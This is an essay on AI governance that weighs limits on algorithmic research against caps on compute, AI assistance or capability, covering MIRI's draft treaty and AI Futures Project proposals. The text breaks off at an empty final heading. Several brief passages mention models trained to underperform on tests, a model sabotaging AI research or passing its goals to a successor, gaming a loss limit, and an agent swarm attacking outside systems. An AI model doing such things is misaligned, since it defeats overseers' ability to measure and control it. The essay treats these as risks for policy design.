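# Would limiting algorithmic improvements slow AI progress?

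## What algorithmic improvements are and how they could be limited

An algorithmic improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in method that yields a more capable model from the same computing power. The change may be to the model's architecture, its training procedure, or how developers choose and handle its data. The other way to get a more capable model is to use more computing power, or "compute". Policymakers have mostly focused on compute. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, describes control over compute as a central tool of AI governance and cites proposals for compute thresholds above which developers would have to report a training run or even abandon it. Because such thresholds don't restrict methods, some people also want to restrict the research that produces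 better ones, but people disagree about whether that would slow AI progress.

The dispute became practical in 2026, because AI systems now do a growing share of this research and the companies that build them have begun to ask for ways to slow it down. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimates its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Neither figure isolates algorithmic improvement, because agents may be writing routine code as well as developing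 new training methods, and a company's overall pace also depends on the chips it has bought. Still, if AI can do the research that makes AI better, a limit on that research might matter more than when only people could do it, or it might be much harder to maintain.

### How a model is made

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a deliberately simplified account of how AI models are developed in November 2026. Developers build a large computer, use it to pre-train a model on a very large amount of unstructured data, and then apply further techniques to draw out what the model can do. During pre-training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives the token that actually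 came next. This process repeats across trillions of tokens.

The usual score for this stage is the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal codebase, now the company's main test set, GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT) scored about 0.99. A recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%. The increase looks modest, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear along the way.

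One example of an algorithmic improvement at this stage is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Until 2022 the leading developers followed a rule that favoured larger models. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that size and text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters to its predecessor Gopher's 280 billion, on more than four times as much text. It used about the same compute as Gopher and did better across a wide range of tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the old error may have lasted so long because it mattered little until training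 runs became huge. The same essay describes developers' earlier switch from the LSTM to the transformer, in 2017 and 2018, as a huge change. The LSTM is a network design that processes text one token after another, while the transformer can process a whole passage in parallel during training, and its advantage grows with the scale of the model.

Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The things models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The best-known improvement in post-training is the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers.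 In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI's RLSlow project produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up this kind of training.

Pre-training loss barely reflects the gain from reasoning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Both models have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Better methods don't explain the whole gap, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and o1 uses more compute on each answer to write out its working.

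### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two routes to a better model in one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, with the base year set at 1. Some invented figures show how it works:

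Base year: A = 1 and C = 10²⁵ operations, so E = 10²⁵.

Some years later: A = 8 and C = 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so E = 4 × 10²⁶.

The later model is about as capable as one that base-year methods would have produced with 40 times the compute. If a treaty had frozen C, effective compute would still have grown eightfold, and if all work on methods had stopped instead, it would have grown fivefold. Because log E = log A + log C, the growth rates of the two factors add, so if one is limited, E still grows with the other. The real growth of A has to be measured, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

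The formula simplifies by treating A as a single number, when its value depends on the scale of training and on how progress is measured. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so the same discovery may help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI gained a lot when judged by the capabilities index but nothing when judged by pre-training loss.

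The two factors are also not independent. Researchers need computing power to try out new methods, as well as to train and serve the final model. *My picture of the present in AI* counts this experiment compute, along with research labour, as an input to algorithmic progress. A cap on chips would therefore slow the growth of A as well as C. How much the growth of A would slow depends on whether more researchers, or better-chosen small experiments, can replace large experiments.

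### Three kinds of algorithm research

"Algorithm research" is a loose term, and a limit that works for one part of it may fail for another.

Researchers in mathematical theory prove theorems about algorithms. A theorem may show that a training method reaches a solution within a certain number of steps, or that no procedure can do a given job without a minimum number of operations. This work has traditionally needed few computers, and other people can check a proof without training a model. It usually affects AI systems indirectly, and often a theorem explains something that practitioners found by trial and error years earlier.

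General algorithms perform exactly specified tasks, such as sorting a list or multiplying two matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and the saving compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a better algorithm could in principle reduce the computation needed for every model. But developers seldom use Strassen's method for training, because it requires more additions and more movement of data in memory, which reduce its advantage on real hardware. Restricting algorithms of this sort would also affect many fields outside AI, including weather forecasting and graphics.

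Experimental deep learning research produced the Chinchilla correction and the reasoning models. A researcher changes the architecture, the data or the training procedure, trains small models with and without the change, and compares the results. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at larger scales, because some gains shrink or disappear there. Theory seldom shows in advance whether a change will help. This work needs compute for experiments and a good deal of programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into research and engineering, where engineering includes code, infrastructure and the supervision of training. Experimental work draws on both.

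A ban on theory might thus harm mathematics a great deal and slow AI very little. A limit on experimental work would reach a main source of better models, but it would have to operate inside a handful of secretive companies. AI may also not speed up all of this work equally. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 resolved one open mathematical question after another, and he thinks a similar run of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He grants that deep learning relies more on experiment than mathematics does, but replies that the field has a long history of missing simple insights for years. The Chinchilla correction is a fairly good example. Extrapolating from mathematics to pre-training is reasonable if researchers lack insight, but the case is weaker if they mostly lack computing time.

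### Where a limit could apply

A government, or a company acting on its own, could intervene at several points:

- It could restrict the research itself, as in a draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would curb dangerous AI research along with the scale of training.
- It could restrict publication, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it cut details from METR's November report that, in the words of its co-founder Sam McCandlish, risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".
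- It could ration the compute for experiments, so that researchers remain free to have ideas but can test fewer of them.
- It could restrict the use of AI in the research, as Anthropic does by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, a rule that the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes together with the company's request for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier developer.
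- It could cap the capability of the resulting model, whatever mix of methods and compute produced it.

Secrecy about a discovery slows only the discoverer's competitors. McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, so the company had a reason to withhold them anyway. A cap on capability does not restrict research directly, but it removes some of the reward for it. Its effect depends heavily on whether it covers development or only release, because a developer barred only from releasing a model could still use it for its own research. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, observe that AI companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. The US government has already restricted access to finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service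 for several weeks, and that officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

Fist and Khan propose something narrower than a general limit on research. Policymakers would identify which automated research activities carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move staff and compute into safety work and applications of existing AI. Fist and Khan say this need not slow innovation as a whole. They don't specify which activities the thresholds would cover, or whether that would depend on an activity's speed or the kind of capability it develops.

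### The debate in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not call for a slowdown yet. A reprint by the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists 1,224 signatures along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Willison (2026) gave the count as 1,324 a few days later. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now. He cited the acceleration since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems. His plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company, moves on to common limits among democracies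 and ends with global coordination. He said that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits tied partly to pre-training loss, and on 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and described the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

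## The case for restricting the research itself

Most people who want to restrict algorithm research also want to limit computing power, and they argue that a limit on compute can't last by itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because better methods would still raise capability under a freeze on training compute. Scher (2025) adds in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this progress would often be hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call better algorithms and better hardware "two horses drawing the same cart off a cliff" in *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

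They all fear artificial superintelligence, which the draft agreement defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could accept the whole argument about methods and still think the danger doesn't justify a ban.

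### How a fixed cap loses its force

Suppose governments cap every training run at 10²⁶ operations while algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, roughly the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates. After two years, a run at the cap achieves what once took 36 times as many operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁷. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by the same factor, to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

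The outcome depends heavily on the rate. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute that later models need to match an earlier level, with post-training included. After two years these rates give:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10²⁶ allows, in base-year operations | Cap that would hold capability constant |
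|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²² |

Governments could lower the cap every year, as the MIRI draft would allow, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller computers. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that they need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level above which the draft bans training. If methods improved sixfold a year for two years, the same 16 chips could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks, or in about twelve weeks at the threefold rate. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone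 could or should monitor those.

The research group Epoch AI has the same worry about misuse. Its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves, though this depends on how fast methods actually improve.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an example of a company using better methods to make up for scarce chips. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, while Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. Epoch AI credits several improvements, including a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the model for each token. Because the models come from different companies, the comparison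 doesn't isolate the effect of method. Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale, which weakens the arithmetic in the table. Researchers measured the historical rates of efficiency improvement while training runs were growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly, and the cap would lose its effect more slowly than the table implies.

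A compute limit would still become less effective over time, as some advocates acknowledge. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group propose halting production of chips that can train frontier models. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Limiting algorithmic research could therefore make such a pause last longer.

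Anthropic's recent delay is a much smaller case. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If that research kept raising efficiency at the sixfold yearly rate, six weeks of it would increase effective compute by about 23%.

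A strict compute cap might also slow the research by limiting experiments, but the evidence for a large effect is weak. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even caps as strict as eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2. But among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a cap may hinder future research more than it would have hindered past research. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, and his result helps explain why the draft restricts research separately from chips.

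### Sudden advances and published methods

An average rate hides large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A regulator who lowered the cap on a steady schedule would have had little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that an approach other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute, in which case rules about large clusters of AI chips would not cover it. They point out that people learn from far less data than current AI models do, which they take as evidence that much better methods exist. This is a reasonable argument that there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will find such a method.

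A government can also reverse a mistake more easily with hardware than with methods. Inspectors can count chips, move them to a monitored building or switch them off. Once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can copy it, and a government cannot remove it from other people's computers or memories. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, credit the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer with starting the whole development of large language models. They fear that another such advance could let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, which would make the measures needed to prevent superintelligence more onerous and less reliable.

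Scher and colleagues face a similar problem with finished models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall those models, so the draft only limits how much more people may train them. A method is even harder to contain, because other researchers only need to understand it to use it, so the restriction has to apply before publication. The draft would require each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

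### What Article VIII would restrict

The detailed rules are in Article VIII of the draft. It covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. That includes machine learning and other approaches to AI, and it names four areas:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required
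- ways of training a model across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The hardware items are included because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. For software, the commentary on the article extends the restriction to algorithms for pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model).

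Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Experimental deep learning is plainly the main target. A theorem that explains why an existing training method works would probably remain legal. A practical algorithm that did matrix multiplication with a tenth of the computation would be harder to classify because it also has uses outside AI.

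An international Research Controls division would classify each activity in the restricted areas as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and neither they nor anyone under their jurisdiction could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list is long because a project can involve several countries. A company in one country might hire a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want all three governments to be responsible.

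Every member country would send a representative to the division, which could redraw the categories as conditions change or when researchers ask. In an emergency, the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that contains the division, could move the boundary at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first, that council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head could therefore tighten the rules quickly, but either country could prevent an emergency restriction from becoming permanent.

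Inspectors would also check the methods used in training. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before the run began. The list would include architectures, data preparation and reinforcement learning algorithms, so a company that secretly discovered a better architecture could not openly use it in a medium-sized run. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some for runs large enough to be banned otherwise.

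The draft's wording is weakest in the research limits, which matter most for algorithms. The compute limits are numbers, and the commentary recommends numerical caps because they prevent disputes over wording. The research limits instead depend on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", so the division would have to decide whether a 20% reduction in training compute counts. Many improvements are about that size, and several together can matter as much as one famous discovery. The division would have to supervise much of ordinary machine learning to stop these gains from accumulating.

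### Slowing research through law and norms

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private. They expect that some people might share results through underground networks, and that a few would carry on whatever the danger. But they claim that research would still slow "a lot" if it were illegal, and more if people widely believed it could kill them. Companies now spend billions of dollars on the work, and universities fund it as ordinary science. They suggest that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

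The 99.9% is a guess. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, so if the guess held for that group, about 70 people would continue. Without an employer, a large cluster or an open literature, they would probably achieve much less than 70 people do at a frontier company. But a government that hired them for a secret project could supply everything they lacked. Scher and colleagues think the number of people who drive frontier development is probably in the hundreds, so the effect would depend a good deal on which 70 continued.

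Norms against dangerous research have precedents. In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which prohibited some especially dangerous experiments. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and Scher says scientific norms against the work developed at the same time. Scher and colleagues think governments could likewise begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. Scher acknowledges that the commercial pressure is far greater in AI. When governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the market for them was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion when he spoke, though a market's size and a company's value aren't strictly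 comparable.

A ban could be useful even if some research continued in secret or in private. With algorithmic efficiency improving sixfold a year, a run of 10²² operations, the largest that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ after about two and a half years. If a ban reduced the improvement to twofold a year, that would take more than six and a half years, so the original thresholds would remain useful to governments for about four years longer. It is unclear whether making the research illegal would slow progress that much, and neither *Why a research ban?* nor the draft agreement gives an estimate.

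### A narrower limit on pre-training methods

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a smaller measure that could begin sooner. The measure builds on Pachocki's proposal, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers keep to common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version in which no company trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months.

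Larsen and colleagues think limiting frontier pre-training runs would help even on its own. But they object that companies would still have a reason to improve their pre-training methods while they waited. The unused methods could be stolen or leaked, and a company could catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or the limit was relaxed. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic has also pointed out that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues therefore suggest that companies also limit progress in pre-training algorithms, and they have published a separate note on how to do this.

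The proposal is much narrower than Article VIII. It concerns one stage of training, whereas the MIRI draft covers every stage and the chips. Larsen and colleagues also envisage a standard that frontier companies adopt and a third party judges, so it wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

Larsen and colleagues would already want technical auditors for the limit on loss, because companies could manipulate the measure. They give the deliberately silly example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because loss is logarithmic, assigning zero probability to a Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, so the model complies with any limit, however capable it is. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would read the pre-training algorithms and data. The same access would presumably let them see when a company had adopted a new method, though they might miss a discovery that researchers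 had tested only in small experiments.

Post-training remains a large gap, because it can raise capability without lowering pre-training loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They conclude that a durable slowdown would need other restrictions too. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between pre-training and later stages, so a company might move an improvement out of pre-training and continue to develop it in a later stage.

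### What the case needs to establish

A decaying compute cap is a reason to restrict research only if better methods would keep raising capability substantially after compute stopped growing. Limiting methods while compute grows freely looks worse than the reverse. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements reduced pre-training loss by more at larger scales, and treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting compute would fail. Developers could get more out of existing methods by building larger computers. The case for restricting research is therefore strongest when compute is limited too, as MIRI proposes. How much the research restriction adds depends on the share of progress that comes from new methods.

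Regulators would also have to recognise an important result before its value was obvious to everyone, without stopping most useful machine learning. A ban on publishing the transformer would come too late if regulators could identify it only after other companies had adopted it. But if they had to restrict every experiment that might lead to the next transformer, the research ban would no longer be as narrow as Scher and colleagues promise.

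The law would then have to change what people and companies do in secret. Scher calls verification one of the plan's weak points even while human researchers do most of the work, and expects verification to become much harder once AI systems do the research. Interviews and job records can help inspectors follow a few thousand specialists, but they reveal little about what thousands of AI agents are working on inside a data centre. If AI speeds up the discovery of new methods before it speeds up the rest of AI development, governments would have less time to introduce a ban that depends on monitoring people.

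## The case for limiting computing power, AI assistance or model capability instead

Some people who want slower AI progress would ration what researchers need to develop new methods, mainly computing power and help from AI models. Others would limit how capable finished models may become. Under either approach, researchers could still devise and publish better architectures, and inspectors would count chips or test models rather than judge research proposals.

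In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero explains why limiting computing power, AI assistance or model capability is an attractive alternative to stopping algorithmic improvement directly. A government that tried to stop it directly would have to restrict what companies, startups and academics may study, and Calero expects such a policy to be very hard to enforce and to sacrifice large benefits. Calero isn't certain that a slowdown will ever be desirable, but considers which tools a government should have ready if AI becomes clearly dangerous, causes mass unemployment or starts to improve itself faster than society can adapt.

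Calero describes a "critical window", a range of capabilities just below a dangerous level, in which preparation achieves the most. In that window, safety researchers can experiment on models close to the ones they fear and use those models to help with the work. A six-month pause long before the window only delays it, and may even shorten it if methods and chips keep improving during the pause. Because nobody knows exactly where the window begins, Calero prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or relax as evidence comes in.

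Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. Like Calero, he wants a slowdown that allows some progress, while Scher and colleagues at MIRI would keep superintelligence out of reach for decades.

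### Reserving compute for customers and published safety research

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed proposals for limiting inputs. The group wrote it in about a week in August 2026 and calls it tentative. It first proposes a pause as a stopgap. A government could require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training new ones. The group warns that companies might generate training data early and save it for later.

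For a longer slowdown, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable, including all training, experiments and any AI agents working on the research. The group offers the 70% and 25% figures as examples.

A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips might be using half of them to develop better models. Under the minimums, it would use 70,000 chips to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for capability work, a tenth of the previous number. The company would still earn money from its customers, so the rule would cost it much less than an order to switch the chips off.

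The minimums are percentages, so they don't set a fixed amount of research. If the company later owned a million chips, its 5% would again come to 50,000. The group wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the percentages, which could correct for this if officials acted quickly. They could use a capabilities index that includes some private tests, to make cheating harder. Companies might still train their models to underperform on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

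A company might also disguise research as serving customers. For example, it could sell computing time to a friendly firm that uses the company's model to produce training data and sends the data back. To prevent this, the group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check the compute figures if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees.

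Companies have so far been reluctant to give outsiders that much access. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, but thezvi writes that neither has given them the same access as employees, partly to protect its intellectual property. An auditor checking compute allocation would need to see at least some of the same material, since a chip serving a customer and a chip generating training data may be running the same model.

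### Why the safety research would have to be public

If companies had to devote compute to safety, someone would ordinarily have to decide which research counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very difficult, because the company knows far more about its own projects and because most research probably contributes to both safety and capabilities. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful.

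The group would therefore replace the judgement with a rule that everything from the safety allocation must be published. Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips from that allocation to look for a better training method. It pays the whole cost of the search, then has to share the method with all its competitors. If it runs the same project on chips from its unrestricted 5%, it can keep the result secret. This gives the company a reason to do its capability research within the 5%, and an auditor mostly needs to check that everything from the safety allocation has been published.

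Full publication would also hinder safety research. Researchers often learn the most by testing the systems a company actually uses, and a company won't allow experiments on its production code if it must then publish that code. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, and would let safety researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Auditors would have complete records and would be instructed to make sure that any capability advance was still published. The minimum would begin at around 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise towards 25% once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

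Publication weakens the incentive to misuse the safety allocation, but it also spreads any capability advances that come out of it. Scher and colleagues would forbid the publication of such methods because nobody can take them back, while the AI Futures Project would have auditors require it. In its modelling, the group assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to them, making the effective capability share 10%. The real figure could be higher if alignment research often yields better training methods. As a fallback, the group would have auditors judge what counts as safety research after all, estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

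### A cap and a tax on research compute

Calero would set a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research and development. By the essay's estimate, the final training run accounts for only about 10% of that total, so limiting training runs alone would leave most of the compute for experiments unrestricted. Calero wants the cap to cover experiments because they produce better methods.

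Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with the amount of research compute they use. A separate limit on individual training runs would be a backstop in case a company evaded the cap and the tax. Calero prefers a cap for harms that could arrive suddenly, such as loss of control over a model or its use in a catastrophic attack, because a cap fixes the quantity of research directly. A tax is better suited to broader social harms, which are likely to grow more smoothly, because it lets companies continue the research they value most and drop the rest.

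A tax becomes less effective as AI becomes more profitable, since companies will pay more to continue. It is also a clumsy way to enforce a definite limit, because a regulator who wanted to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ operations would have to guess the tax rate at which no company would attempt one. With a cap, the regulator is instead uncertain about the cost, and a badly chosen cap could ruin companies or make no difference to them for years. Calero also considers tradable permits, like those for carbon emissions, but finds them less suitable. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, whereas an operation at a frontier laboratory isn't equivalent to one at a small startup.

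Calero rejects several simpler measures because they would restrict the wrong activity. A moratorium on data centres would affect ordinary customers as much as research. It would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A flat tax on the text that models produce would discourage people from using AI but do little about the danger, which comes mostly from more capable models.

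A fixed cap on research compute would avoid the problem with percentages, because the hypothetical company could use no more chips for research if it had a million than if it had 100,000. But the cap would slow algorithmic improvement only to the extent that new methods need large experiments, and Barnett's catalogue of past innovations gives some reason to doubt that most of them do. Calero's cap would presumably also cover the chips that run AI research agents. Those agents did little of the work in developing the methods in Barnett's catalogue.

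### Waiting before a new model can help build the next

A government could also restrict which AI models companies use in research. As an alternative to the compute minimums, the AI Futures Project suggests that, for AI research and development, companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A regulator could instead bar models that score above a certain level on a capabilities index, but the group considers this more complicated.

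According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Under the rule, if Mythos finished training in February, its developers could not have used it to build better models until November, about five months after the company stopped holding it back. The AI Futures Project sees this reversal of the usual order as an advantage, because society would have time to react to a model before it began to speed up research. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research or secretly give its successor its own goals.

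Another attraction is that the age rule has little effect unless AI is accelerating research a great deal. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to burden companies very little. In the group's modelling, the rule likewise allowed faster progress than the compute minimums at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, where the group thinks extra time is worth more.

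Amodei's waiting periods, 14 days at Anthropic and 60 to 90 days in his proposed law, work the same way but are much shorter. A qualified agency could extend the legal wait, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) explains. Both versions exempt safety work. Amodei argued that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

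The length of the wait matters most if each model builds the next one with little human help. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, a 90-day wait four, and a nine-month rule fewer than two. Major models now come months apart, so a 14-day wait would add little delay. It would become a serious constraint only in circumstances that Amodei regards as too dangerous to allow.

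*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) makes a similar objection. Häggström wants development to stop, and finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the capability level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, giving people considerably more time to notice a problem and respond.

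The exemption for safety work brings back the definition problem that the AI Futures Project tried to avoid through publication. *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic for deciding by itself what counts as safety work. During the 14 days, an engineer might use a new model to improve the system that monitors other models, and that improvement might later help the company run larger training experiments. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from its age rule too, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. One possible compromise is to allow safety research with new models only inside the published allocation.

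Auditors would also have to recognise AI research. Asking a new model to propose a better architecture clearly counts, but employees also use models to repair ordinary software that the research depends on. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference with some practice. They would need access to records of what the models were doing, and a company could make their job harder by splitting a research project into many innocuous-looking requests.

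### Whether China would catch up

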